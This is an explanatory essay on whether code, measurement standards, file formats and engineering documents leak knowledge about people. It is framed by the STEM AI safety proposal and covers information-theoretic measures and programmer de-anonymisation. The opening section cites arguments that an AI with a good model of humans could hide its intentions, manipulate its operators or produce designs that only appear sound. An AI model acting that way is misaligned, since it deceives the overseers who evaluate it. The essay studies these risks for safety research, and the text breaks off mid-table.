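# What scientific and technical data reveal about people

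## What it means for technical data to leak knowledge about people

A technical corpus is a training set meant to hold only code, mathematics, science, engineering documents and measurements. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training powerful systems only on such a corpus, so that the systems become good at science while learning little about people. This would work only if proofs, programs and sensor readings contain little about the people who produced them. It is hard to test whether that is true, partly because people mean several different things by it.

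### The STEM AI proposal

The best-known version is STEM AI, named for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave it that name in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network computes, to check that it is not modeling anything outside its "sandbox" of technical problems. Arbital's wiki entry *Behaviorist genie* describes a forerunner, an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but is not allowed to model minds beyond a short list of permitted kinds.

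The main reason for wanting such ignorance is to reduce the risk of deception. A human model is a system's internal means of predicting what people want, think or do, and Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that a system with a good one is harder to check. Their example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers run it on made-up city data, and the designs look sensible. If the AI has no human model, this is decent evidence that the designs are sensible. If it has one, it may have found designs that people approve of whether or not they are sensible. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model makes it much easier to hide intentions or manipulate the operators, so a software bug in a system that has one could do more harm.

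Hubinger acknowledged drawbacks to STEM AI. A model that reasons only about its sandbox could still build other models that reason about the world outside it. STEM AI also could not help align later systems with human wishes, since its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* takes the opposite approach. It describes a predictive model meant to cover everything from the motion of particles to human behaviour, whose safety is meant to come from its lack of desires.

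Present-day science models are a partial precedent. Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Polymathic AI, a group whose models are meant to work across disciplines, with one project on active regions of the sun's surface. But a model can work across disciplines without anyone having checked what it learned about scientists.

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raised the difficulty that matters most for a corpus builder, under the heading "implicit human models". Even seemingly independent tasks, they wrote, "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Transit tasks clearly involve people, who are the passengers. Less obviously, a puzzle carries information about its designer, especially if the designer tuned it to stand in for some human problem. They did not estimate how much information leaks. In *Avoiding the instrumental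 policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) thought some leakage was inevitable, since human artifacts show how humans reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

### Traces and bits

A trace is any feature of technical data that would probably be different if the data's makers or users were not human. For example, writing the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's in base ten is a trace, but the ratio itself is not, because it is the same for everyone. Leakage happens when a system gains knowledge about people through traces in data that is not about people.

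Data that seems to have nothing to do with people can still contain traces of them. The rules of chess are a trace by the definition above, because people invented the game and adjusted it over centuries until they enjoyed it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the game-playing program AlphaZero as taking in "zero human data", because it learned chess from the rules and from play against itself. That is right in the ordinary sense of "human data", which doesn't include the rules of a game.

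How much a reasoner learns from a trace depends on what it believed beforehand. A prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing the data, and a bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reasoner puts the odds that the makers of a corpus have ten fingers at 1 to 15, or about 6%. It then finds that every number in the corpus is in base ten, which it considers eight times as likely from ten-fingered makers as from others. Eight is three doublings, so this provides three bits of evidence and raises the odds to 8 to 15, about 35%. Next it finds drawings of an input device with ten keys, which it considers four times as likely from ten-fingered makers. That adds two bits and raises the odds to 32 to 15, about 68%.

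Bits add up this way only when each observation provides new information. Another billion numbers in base ten would add almost nothing, because makers who write one number in base ten usually write the rest that way. For the same reason, a builder who deletes 99% of the instances of a trace may leave nearly all of its evidence in place.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing X. A reasoner with even odds on whether the makers sleep at night has one bit of uncertainty. If the data point to the right answer nine times in ten, whichever answer is true, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The same signal shifts the odds from even to 9 to 1, which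 is slightly more than three bits of evidence. The two measures are not interchangeable, even though both are in bits, because mutual information with a yes-or-no fact can never exceed one bit and evidence for a hypothesis has no upper limit.

Mutual information is awkward to apply to human nature because it requires a quantity that could have been different, and there is only one humanity. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that nobody can repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different. Any figure for the mutual information between a corpus and "what people are like" therefore depends on someone's prior over what the corpus's makers could have been like.

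### Presence, extraction and learning

Arguments over whether a corpus is free of knowledge about people often treat three separate questions as one: whether the information is present in the data, whether any reasoner could extract it, and whether a given model learns it in training. The answers can differ for the same corpus.

Data can contain information that a reader can't extract, and encryption is the clearest example. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are noise to a reader with ordinary resources.

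Xu and colleagues turned this into a formal measure, usable information. It starts from a "predictive family" V, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Find the rule in V that best predicts Y without any input, and measure its average error in bits; then do the same with the data X as input. The usable information is the drop in error:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here ∅ stands for an empty input. When V contains every possible rule, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, it can be close to zero even when mutual information is high, as with the encrypted messages.

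*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that the measure is practical to estimate because it takes only two trained models, one that receives the input and one that receives a blank. A corpus builder could train one model to predict, say, a programmer's time zone from source files and another to predict it from a blank input, then compare their errors. The result applies only to observers using the same family of models. A stronger family may find more, so a low score from a small model is weak evidence about what a large one could extract.

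Christiano's broader objection is to "security through obscurity", where safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. It applies here because an estimate of what can be extracted from a corpus can go out of date as systems improve, even if the corpus doesn't change. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines the extreme case, a reasoner that infers a great deal from very little. Xu and colleagues offer mild reassurance, noting that predicting an effect from its cause is usually easier than the reverse. People are the cause and the corpus is the effect, so inferring facts about people from the data tends to be the harder direction, but because this is only usually true, it is weak support for a safety case.

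What a model learns also depends on what the training task rewards, how much computing power the developers use, and even the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as, roughly, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from a dataset. In one experiment, they trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. Both formats contained the same information, but with enough computing power the models extracted more structure from the position-first format, where they had to work out how a game could have reached that position. With little computing power, the difference disappeared.

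A second experiment by the same group is more directly relevant to removing material from a corpus. They took a row of 32 binary cells, applied a fixed updating rule four times, and trained a language model to predict the outcome from the starting row. Then they hid some of the starting cells. The model appeared to learn to try every possible filling for the hidden cells and discard those that conflicted with the outcome as it appeared. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, but training still favored inferring them because it improved the model's predictions. A model faces a broadly similar task when a builder deletes the human causes of some data but leaves their effects. The experiment doesn't show how often inferring those causes from a real corpus would take little enough computation to be worth learning.

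Judging what a model learned from technical data also requires knowing what it was trained on before. General pretraining on ordinary web text teaches a model a lot about people, so if the model later shows an understanding of human motives, the technical data may have contributed nothing.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

Rewriting data without consulting anything new cannot add information about people. This is a case of the data processing inequality. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) gives the looser general statement that post-processing cannot increase information. If W is what people are like, X is the original corpus and Y is the rewritten one, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W). Finzi and colleagues state the inequality for random rewriting as well as for fixed rules, so it covers a program that replaces every name in a file with a random string.

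This is reassuring for someone cleaning a corpus, but it holds only if the cleaning consults nothing new, and that condition is easy to break. If the builder asks a language model with general pretraining to rewrite code comments in a neutral style, the model is a second source of information about people, and its word choices can add traces that the original files lacked. The inequality then applies only to the files and the model taken together, so it no longer guarantees that the cleaned corpus reveals no more about people than the original files did.

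The data processing inequality also limits only how much information is present, not how usable it is. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of rewriting that makes information more usable. The decrypted text contains nothing that was not in the ciphertext, but a reader can now use it. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two results by noting that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This can happen by accident. A builder who converts timestamps from a dozen formats into one for tidiness adds no information about the makers' working hours, but may make those hours much easier for a model to learn.

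### Five grades of knowledge

"Knowledge about people" ranges from the fact that somebody made the data to a named engineer's home address. Dividing this range into five grades is enough to keep most arguments clear.

| Grade | What a reasoner would know | A trace that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Some agent made or selected the data | A checksum at the end of each file |
| 2. Bodies and senses | The makers' size, limbs, hearing and sight | The dimensions of a tool handle |
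| 3. Institutions | They have property, employers, laws and markets | A licence notice at the top of a program |
| 4. Psychology | What they want, overlook, fear and believe | A dialogue box that asks for confirmation before deleting |
| 5. Individuals | Facts about one particular person | An email address in a project's version history |

A corpus fails at a grade if the reasoner in question could learn facts of that grade from it. It can fail at one grade and pass at another because different features of the data carry them. An email address in a version history identifies an individual but reveals almost nothing about how that person thinks. A table of reaction times with the names removed reveals plenty about psychology and, if the anonymisation holds, identifies no one. A filter for names and addresses would therefore help at the grade of individuals but would not remove the confirmation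 box.

Knowledge of one grade can lead to knowledge of another. A licence notice is a fact about institutions, but a reasoner that works out why programmers attach one also learns that some people would otherwise copy the work, which is a fact about what people want.

Which failures matter depends on why the builder wanted a clean corpus. The dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, manipulation and designs that merely look good, mostly involve psychology. By their argument, it matters little if a corpus reveals that people have ten fingers and favor base ten, but a good deal if it reveals which warnings they click past without reading. Arbital's entry sets a stricter standard, which would require a reliable way to notice whenever the AI models a human, including when it models something else that humans have partly affected. Humans have partly affected every file in a technical corpus,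 if only by choosing to include it, so a builder who adopts that standard has failed at the grade of existence before training begins.

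## What source code says about its authors and users

Source code is the obvious first thing to include in a technical corpus, because programmers have published a great deal of it and a computer can run it to check whether it works. Code corpora also contain a lot of text that programmers write for each other and for the people who will use their programs.

### What code corpora contain

StarCoder is an open code model trained entirely on data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, estimated that roughly 20% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) were natural language. By volume, about 10% of the data came from Markdown files, which are mostly documentation, 7% from issues, where people report bugs and ask for features, 4% from HTML pages, and 2% from notebooks, which mix code with explanation. These sources add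 up to 22.4%, which understates the amount of human prose because it excludes comments in ordinary code files. Commits, which are saved changes with a message describing each one, made up another 4%.

The cleaning rules favored material written by people. Li and colleagues removed bot comments from the issues and treated the number of people in a discussion as a sign of quality. They replaced usernames with numbers, which hid the names but preserved who was answering whom. They also attached a rough count of GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, to some of the files, so the model could learn what sort of code people like.

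Later corpora drew on even more text from outside the code. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Coder* (2025) used about 1 trillion tokens of GitHub files, 1.2 trillion tokens of code-related web pages and 100 billion tokens of commits, so more than half of the material came from web pages, including forums and e-commerce sites. The developers used a language model to score the GitHub files for, among other things, a reasonable amount of comments and consistent names. When they trained a further filter to find the best code, the negative examples included files that scored well but lacked comments. They also discarded automatically generated code. The filtering therefore favored signs of human authorship, nearly the opposite of what a builder would want for a corpus without people in it.

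The same is true of several 2026 recipes. The largest code source in the first training phase of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is web code together with the tutorials, question threads and blog posts around it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes placing each project's README, its introduction for human readers, before its code. The corpus in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) has 68.6 billion tokens from about 10 million pull requests, changes that one programmer proposes and others review. Some corpora have less prose. *Seed-Coder* reports that an earlier model, DeepSeek-Coder, was trained on 87% code and 13% natural language. But anyone who starts from an existing code corpus will probably have to remove a lot.

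### From comments to constants

Comments and commit messages contain much of the most direct information about people, but they are also the easiest layer to remove, since a program runs the same without them. Li and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark personal details in 12,000 code files, many of which were chosen because they were likely to contain some. The workers marked 5,900 names, more than half of them in licence headers, the comments at the top of a file that identify its owner. Commit messages are also valuable because they record what a programmer was trying to do. *Seed-Coder* trains a model to predict code changes from their commit messages and some surrounding files, which gives it practice at predicting what people do from what they say they want.

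An identifier is the name that a programmer gives to a variable, function or file. In *NATGEN*, Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) distinguish between a formal channel in code, which the computer uses, and a natural channel of names and comments, which people use. They rewrote programs in six ways that kept the meaning but looked odd, and trained a model to restore the originals. It succeeded 99% of the time when they had inserted code that never runs, but only 40% of the time when they had renamed variables. They renamed only some of the variables in each program, which left the other names as clues, so the model would probably succeed less than 40% of the time if every name were gone.

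Renaming does much less to hide what a program does. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid comparison signs such as "<" and asked a model to fill them in. Replacing the names of local variables with meaningless ones reduced the model's performance by between under 1% and 4%. They left function names unchanged, so this was a fairly easy test. Still, a builder who renames everything should assume that a model can often work out what a function computes, and then guess why somebody wanted it.

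String literals, the pieces of text inside a program such as error messages and button labels, can reveal facts about the people who wrote them. *Seed-Coder* prints a small script that turns temperatures into words, as an example of tidy code with mistakes in it. According to its description, the script labels anything below 0 "Freezing", 11 to 20 "Cold", 21 to 30 "Normal" and above 40 "Very Hot". A reasoner who knows that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius can identify the unit, then infer that the makers are comfortable at around 25 degrees, which is a fact about their bodies. The script also checks for temperatures that are both below 0 and above 1, the sort of slip people make when typing similar lines repeatedly.

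Programmers who test a sign-up form invent customers with plausible names, ages and addresses. Crowd workers marked 318 placeholder names and 1,407 placeholder email addresses. Li and colleagues reasonably said that these need no masking because they don't reveal anyone's private information, but the invented names still show what names look like.

Many programs also depend on tables of facts about human societies. The time zone database records when each region changed its clocks, including for daylight saving, which makes sense only for creatures that are awake in the day and keep fixed schedules. Locale tables record which day starts the week and how to write a date. Currency tables list the units of money, and address tables show that people live at fixed places in towns within countries. The Unicode standard assigns a number and an English name to each of more than 150,000 written characters,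 including an emoji called "face with tears of joy".

Filters may remove some of these tables by accident. Li and colleagues discarded 98% of the volume of JSON files and 90% of YAML files, two common data formats, so that the model would learn the formats without memorizing the contents. This doesn't remove tables inside ordinary code files. Removing those on purpose would break programs that depend on them, such as a calendar program.

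Source code also encodes institutions. A payroll program for American workers may multiply pay by 1.5 for every hour past 40 in a week. Even with all the names removed, a reader can see that a quantity becomes more expensive past a threshold, a rule with no basis in physics. Unix file permissions distinguish the owner, the owner's group and everyone else, which shows that people keep things from each other and cooperate in groups. Age checks show that a society trusts its members with more as they get older. A builder can't remove this logic without defeating the program's purpose, which is to implement the institution's rules.

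Constants that reflect human limits are harder to spot. By default, Windows counts two clicks within half a second as a double-click, which suits the speed of a human finger. Games redraw the screen 60 times a second because players would notice a much slower rate. A login page that allows five wrong passwords leaves room for an account owner who mistypes. Other constants look similar but have nothing to do with people, such as how long one server waits for another. A reasoner, or anyone trying to remove only the human constants, would have to work out which are which.

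### One function in four versions

The following function is invented, but any clinic's website might have one like it.

```python
# Dr Osei asked for the three-strikes rule after all the no-shows in May.
def book_visit(patient, day, hour):
    if day in ("Sat", "Sun") or hour < 9 or hour >= 17:
        return "Sorry, the clinic is closed then."
    if patient.age < 16 and patient.guardian is None:
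        return "Please bring a parent or guardian."
    if patient.missed_visits >= 3:
        return "Please phone us to book."
    schedule(patient, day, hour)
    send_reminder(patient, hours_before=24)
    return "You're booked!"
```

Deleting the comment on the first line gives the second version. Renaming the identifiers gives the third:

```python
def f1(v1, v2, v3):
    if v2 in ("Sat", "Sun") or v3 < 9 or v3 >= 17:
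        return "Sorry, the clinic is closed then."
    if v1.a1 < 16 and v1.a2 is None:
        return "Please bring a parent or guardian."
    if v1.a3 >= 3:
        return "Please phone us to book."
    f2(v1, v2, v3)
    f3(v1, k1=24)
    return "You're booked!"
```

Replacing the strings and numbers with arbitrary symbols leaves only the control flow, the order of tests and actions:

```python
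def f1(v1, v2, v3):
    if v2 in S1 or v3 < C1 or v3 >= C2:
        return R1
    if v1.a1 < C3 and v1.a2 is None:
        return R2
    if v1.a3 >= C4:
        return R3
    f2(v1, v2, v3)
    f3(v1, k1=C5)
    return R4
```

| Version | What still follows about people |
|---|---|
| As written | A doctor called Osei works at this clinic. Patients failed to turn up in May, and she wanted a penalty. |
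| Without the comment | People get ill and see specialists by appointment. They work by day and rest two days in seven. Adults answer for the young. People forget appointments, and reminders help. Staff apologize when they refuse a request. |
| With renamed identifiers | Almost all of the same facts, because the strings explain the variables. |
| Bare control flow | Somebody wanted a system that accepts some requests and refuses others. |

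Renaming removes very little information because the strings remain. The name `v1.a1` is meaningless, but the variable must be an age because a value below 16 triggers a request for a parent. A builder who measured success by the number of names replaced would report nearly complete removal even though almost all the information remained.

Numbers can also reveal things about people. If the builder removes the strings but leaves 9, 17, 16, 3 and 24, this function on its own could be controlling a valve. But a corpus may hold thousands of booking, payroll and delivery programs. If 9 and 17 keep appearing near 24 and 7, a reasoner that knows the length of the planet's day could work out that the programs' makers are active for about a third of it. Keeping only the control flow is much safer, but nearly useless for learning what programs are for.

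### Identifying authors by their style

Even without obvious signs of who wrote it, source code can reveal its author through layout and style. Spaces and line breaks, which automatic formatters can standardize, matter little. Style in the broader sense includes how deeply a programmer nests one test inside another and whether she writes one long function or several short ones.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, tested whether coding style identifies programmers. They used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a contest where everyone solves the same problems, because otherwise a classifier might separate authors by what their programs do. They collected nine programs from each author, averaging about 70 lines, and trained a classifier on eight of each author's programs to identify who wrote the ninth.

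The classifier identified the right author 95% of the time among 250 authors who had solved the same nine problems. It was right 98% of the time when the programs came from a mixture of years, perhaps because the authors had then solved different problems. Among 1,600 authors, it was right about 93% of the time. Identifying one author out of 1,600 takes 10.6 bits of information, and by Fano's inequality, that accuracy implies that the programs contained at least 9.5 of those bits.

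Caliskan-Islam and colleagues started with about 120,000 measurable features and found 928 that helped identify who wrote a program. Only 1% of those concerned layout, while 44% concerned syntax, meaning how the parts of a program fit together. In a smaller test with 62 authors, syntactic features alone gave 96% accuracy, and all the other features together gave 89%. However, the syntactic features included counts of the names and values in each program, so this doesn't show that structure alone is enough to identify an author.

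Software can often identify who wrote a program even after compiling, which turns source code into instructions for a processor and removes comments, layout and most names. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) partly reconstructed source code from compiled contest programs and trained a classifier on 53 features of the result. It picked the right author out of 100 in 96% of cases, compared with 1% for random guessing, and out of 600 in 83%. With 100 authors, accuracy fell to 89% when compiler settings rearranged the programs for speed, and to 88% when a tool deliberately scrambled their structure and the classifier was also trained on scrambled programs. Removing the remaining symbol names had a larger effect, reducing accuracy by 24%.

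These were favorable conditions because each contest program has one author, the classifier had labeled examples from every candidate, and Caliskan and colleagues assumed they knew which compiler and settings had produced each program. On real projects by 50 GitHub authors, accuracy fell to 65%. The researchers didn't test programs with several authors, though a lot of commercial software has dozens.

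Later research has studied both how to recognize programmers by their coding style and how to prevent it. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) surveys work that treats coding style as a behavioral biometric, a habit that identifies a person as handwriting does, including work on attacks designed to fool the classifiers. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022) considers the difficulties of deliberately hiding who wrote a program. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) notes that disguising one's style or imitating someone else's can sharply reduce the accuracy of authorship recognition. Style therefore persists when nobody is trying to hide it, as is normally the case for code in a training corpus.

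Even so, if the corpus contains no names, style can link two files by the same author but can't identify the author unless one of the files is signed somewhere. A liking for deeply nested tests also reveals very little about what a person wants or fears. Style may reveal something about ability, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that more skilled programmers were easier to identify. For a builder concerned about manipulation, though, the appointment reminder is a bigger problem than the author's nesting habits.

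### Repetition, habit and grammar

Programmers also share habits. Hindle and colleagues first applied language models to code in 2012, using simple models that predict each token from the few before it. They found that real programs are repetitive and predictable, much as ordinary language is. Researchers call this the naturalness of software and have disputed its cause. It could reflect human habit, or it could be a by-product of syntax, since programming languages require the same brackets, semicolons and keywords again and again.

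Syntax must explain some of the repetition, but not all of it. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a loop that repeats while a condition holds. In Java, a programmer can write it with `while`, or with `for` and two empty slots, to the same effect, yet developers use `while`. Ahmed and colleagues argue that because programmers write code for other programmers to read, there is often just one natural way to write a given meaning. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that people find unnatural versions harder to understand. These arguments establish that habit plays a role, but not how much of the repetition it accounts for.

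Programmers may share a habit for reasons that aren't specific to humans. For example, any writer who disliked wasted symbols might prefer `while` to a `for` with two empty slots. Habits that help a reader with a limited memory, such as splitting a long calculation into short, named steps, are stronger evidence of humanity, because a machine that could hold a million lines in memory would have less reason to adopt them.

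The dispute matters less to a corpus builder than to software engineers, because syntax is also partly a human trace. People designed programming languages and chose English words for the keywords. But syntax is the same in every file, so, as with base ten, there is almost no further evidence in it after the first example. A builder could also remove much of the syntax by converting every program to a more abstract notation. Habits vary from one situation to the next, and Caliskan and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of them would survive the conversion.

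### Code written by models

Models now write a lot of new code. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 GitHub report that users of its Copilot assistant relied on it for 35% of their code in some languages, and assistants have become much more capable since. Model developers also deliberately add machine-written code to training sets. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus that combines code from GitHub with synthetic examples. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic question-answering and code-review data, as well as summaries, commit messages and task descriptions added to existing code.

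A corpus containing only code that models wrote would probably reveal less about individuals, because such code has no single human author whose habits a classifier could learn, and it tends to be more uniform. The *Seed-Coder* developers observed that instructions written by models are usually well structured and complete, while those from real users are more casual and varied. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* uses the same tendency by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to disguise who wrote them.

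For institutions and psychology, there is much less reason for optimism. A model with general pretraining was trained on text about clinics, weekends and forgetful patients. If asked for a booking function, it will probably produce opening hours, a rule for children and a polite refusal, whether or not the request mentioned them. Those choices come from the writing of many people. Machine-written code could even contain more traces than the code it replaces, because models often add explanatory comments that a hurried programmer would have left out. The *Mellum2* summaries and commit messages are a clear example, since they add prose to code that may have had little.

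How much code reveals about people depends more on the writer's training than on whether the writer is a machine. A search program that tries millions of instruction sequences and keeps the fastest isn't trained on anything people wrote, so its output would reflect people mainly through the choice of task and processor. Code from a chatbot is at the other extreme, because chatbots are trained on large amounts of human writing. A researcher could compare both with human code by collecting programs of all three kinds for the same tasks, then training small models from scratch to measure how much usable information each kind contains about the intended users, such as their working hours.

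## What units, standards and manufactured objects say about human bodies

Programmers often take the constants that reflect human limits from sources such as a published standard, a file format or the dimensions of a keyboard. A technical corpus would include many of these sources themselves, because engineers depend on them. They mostly reveal facts about bodies and senses. Some contain measurements of human eyes, ears or organs, while others have only a loose historical connection with the body.

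### Units with a human measurement inside

An engineer could explain every base unit of the International System of Units (SI) except the candela to someone who had never met a person. The candela measures luminous intensity, the amount of visible light a source sends in a given direction. *Standards for the SI Base Units*, from Japan's national measurement institute (NMIJ), describes luminous intensity as the only psychophysical quantity in the SI, meaning that it depends on how a physical stimulus affects perception.

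The definition looks purely physical. BIPM's *SI unit*, a page from the international bureau that maintains the SI, equates one candela with 1/683 of a watt per steradian (a unit of solid angle) at a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz. The human part enters when a source emits other frequencies, because people see some better than others. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the candela* (2021) gives the conversion, which for daylight vision is approximately:

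Φᵥ = 683 × ∫ Φₑ(λ) V(λ) dλ

Here Φₑ(λ) is the light's power at each wavelength λ, V(λ) is the eye's relative sensitivity to that wavelength, and Φᵥ is the amount of visible light in lumens. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) tabulates V(λ) from 360 to 830 nanometres, with a peak of 1 at 555 nanometres. One watt of green light at 555 nanometres is therefore 683 lumens, while one watt of red light at 650 nanometres, where V(λ) is 0.107, is 73 lumens.

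The number 683 reveals little about eyes, because the SI's governing body chose it in 1979 to make the new candela match the old one. Earlier standards were based on a glowing platinum furnace, a gas lamp and a candle. The frequency is more informative, because it lies at the peak of daylight vision, and the table of V(λ) is more informative still. BIPM's *Principles Governing Photometry* (2019) adds a second curve for eyes adapted to the dark and a blend of the two for dusk. The document also names the eye's two kinds of receptor, cones and rods, so a reasoner wouldn't have to infer them from the curves.

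The CIE's "standard observer" for colour is a set of three curves that describe how people match colours. In the late 1920s, W. D. Wright in London showed ten people a patch of single-wavelength light beside a mixture of red, green and blue light, and they adjusted the mixture until the two looked the same. J. Guild ran a similar experiment with seven people. Broadbent reconstructs how the two men's results became the 1931 standard in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*.

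Three lights were enough to make the matches, which implies that the eye reduces any spectrum to three numbers. The curves alone don't show how sensitive each type of cone is, because infinitely many linear combinations of them predict the same matches. The CIE later adopted measured sensitivities for the three types of cone, in 2006, according to BIPM's *CCPR-CIE Expert Workshop on 100 years of V(λ) and Future of Photometry*.

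There are similar documents for hearing. ISO's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023) specifies how intense pure tones of different frequencies, from 20 to 12,500 hertz, must be to sound equally loud. The contours apply to people listening with both ears to a source directly in front of them, and engineers measure the sound where the centre of the listener's head would be. Sound-level meters use a simpler correction called A-weighting, which takes 19.1 decibels off a tone at 100 hertz, leaves 1,000 hertz unchanged and adds slightly over one decibel at 2,500. The zero of the decibel scale for sound in air, 20 micropascals, is roughly the faintest 1,000-hertz tone that a young person can hear.

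The sievert, the unit of radiation dose to people, contains a list of organs. The calculation starts with absorbed dose in grays, or joules per kilogram, which apply equally to a person and a brick. The formula for "effective dose" in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) is:

E = Σ_T w_T Σ_R w_R D_{T,R}

D_{T,R} is the dose to tissue T from radiation of type R, w_R reflects how damaging that radiation is, and w_T reflects the tissue's share of the total harm. GreenFacts' *Tissue weighting factors* lists values of w_T, including 0.12 for the lungs, 0.04 for the liver and 0.01 for the brain. X-rays have a w_R of 1, so 10 milligrays of X-rays to the lungs alone count as 1.2 millisieverts, and the same dose to the brain alone counts as 0.1 millisieverts. The list also includes the prostate and the uterus, which shows that there are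 two sexes.

According to ICRP's glossary, when people take in radioactive material, specialists add up the resulting dose over 50 years for an adult but up to age 70 for a child. This suggests that adulthood starts at about 20 and that 70 is a normal age to reach. The glossary also gives 2,200 cubic metres as the volume of air a worker breathes in a working year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that is about 18 litres a minute.

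### File formats that discard what people miss

A JPEG file contains a rough description of human sight, even if the photograph shows only a mineral sample. The encoder first separates brightness (Y) from colour, usually with the formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, so green counts for more towards brightness than red and blue combined. Many encoders then halve the resolution of the two colour channels in both directions, which reduces the average from three numbers per pixel to one and a half.

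Next, the encoder splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which many encoders scale up or down, the entries range from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for a fine one. A strength of 46 divided by 10 rounds to 5, which the decoder restores as 50. If the same strength is divided by 121, it rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. The example table for colour has 99 in most positions.

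A reasoner can infer that the viewers are bad at seeing fine detail, especially in colour, but not exactly how bad, because that depends on how far they sit from the screen. Each file contains the tables, and the rounding usually leaves detectable patterns in the pixels even if someone later saves the picture in another format.

MP3 and similar audio formats exploit masking, in which a loud sound stops people from hearing quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. The encoder estimates how much error each band of frequencies can hide, then stores the band with just enough precision to keep the error below that level. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly matching the ear's resolution. Each file shows only how the encoder handled one piece of sound, so reconstructing the masking rules would take many files. But an encoder's source code contains the rules themselves,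 and a code corpus is likely to include several encoders.

Audio sampling rates are easier to interpret. Capturing a frequency requires more than two samples per cycle, so a compact disc, with 44,100 samples a second, can hold frequencies up to 22,050 hertz. Traditional digital telephony uses 8,000 samples a second, so it loses everything above 4,000 hertz. To a reasoner who can work out that telephones are meant for speech, the two rates suggest that people can hear much higher frequencies than they need to understand speech.

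### Dimensions fitted to bodies

Building codes set dimensions to fit human bodies. The International Building Code, a model code that most American states use in some form, generally limits steps in public buildings to 178 millimetres high and requires them to be at least 279 millimetres deep. Under an old architects' rule, two step heights plus one depth should equal a comfortable pace. For steps with these dimensions, the total is 635 millimetres, a plausible pace for someone walking slowly. The centres of neighbouring keys on a full-size keyboard are about 19 millimetres apart, which suits fingertips slightly narrower than that.

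Designers usually size an object for people near one end of the range of body sizes, rather than for the average person. They find that range in anthropometric tables, which record how body measurements vary across a population. A doorway has to be high enough for tall people, and a shelf has to be low enough for short people to reach. A single dimension therefore tends to show a limit on body size, and finding the middle of the range requires objects designed for opposite limits.

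Thermal-comfort standards have their own units. The met is the heat that a seated person gives off, about 58 watts per square metre of skin, and the clo is the insulation of a typical business suit, 0.155 square metres kelvin per watt. ISO 7730, the international standard for indoor comfort, combines these with air temperature, humidity and air movement to predict how people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Because people disagree about what temperature is comfortable, the standard's formula predicts that 5% will be dissatisfied even when the predicted average rating is zero.

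### Conventions with a weaker link

Base ten is only loosely linked to anatomy, though it is the usual example of the body's influence on mathematics. The Babylonians used base sixty and the Maya used base twenty, even though both had ten fingers. The division of a circle into 360 degrees probably descends from Babylonian arithmetic, so it reflects cultural inheritance more than anatomy. A careful reasoner who found decimal numbers mixed with 360 degrees and 60 minutes in a corpus would have some reason to doubt that counting systems follow anatomy at all.

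The foot is named after the body part, but it is defined as exactly 0.3048 metres, perhaps 15% longer than a typical man's bare foot. Keyboard keys are sized to fit fingers, but the QWERTY arrangement of letters comes from the history of typewriters, so it reveals less about the body.

### Reconstructing a body from eight standards

Suppose a reasoner knows physics but has never encountered people, and tries to infer as much as it can about the human body from the eight entries below, which come from ordinary engineering documents. The entries exclude radiation-protection documents because those state height and weight directly.

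| Standard value | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Doorways at least 2,032 mm high | International Building Code |
| Handrails 864 to 965 mm above the stairs | International Building Code |
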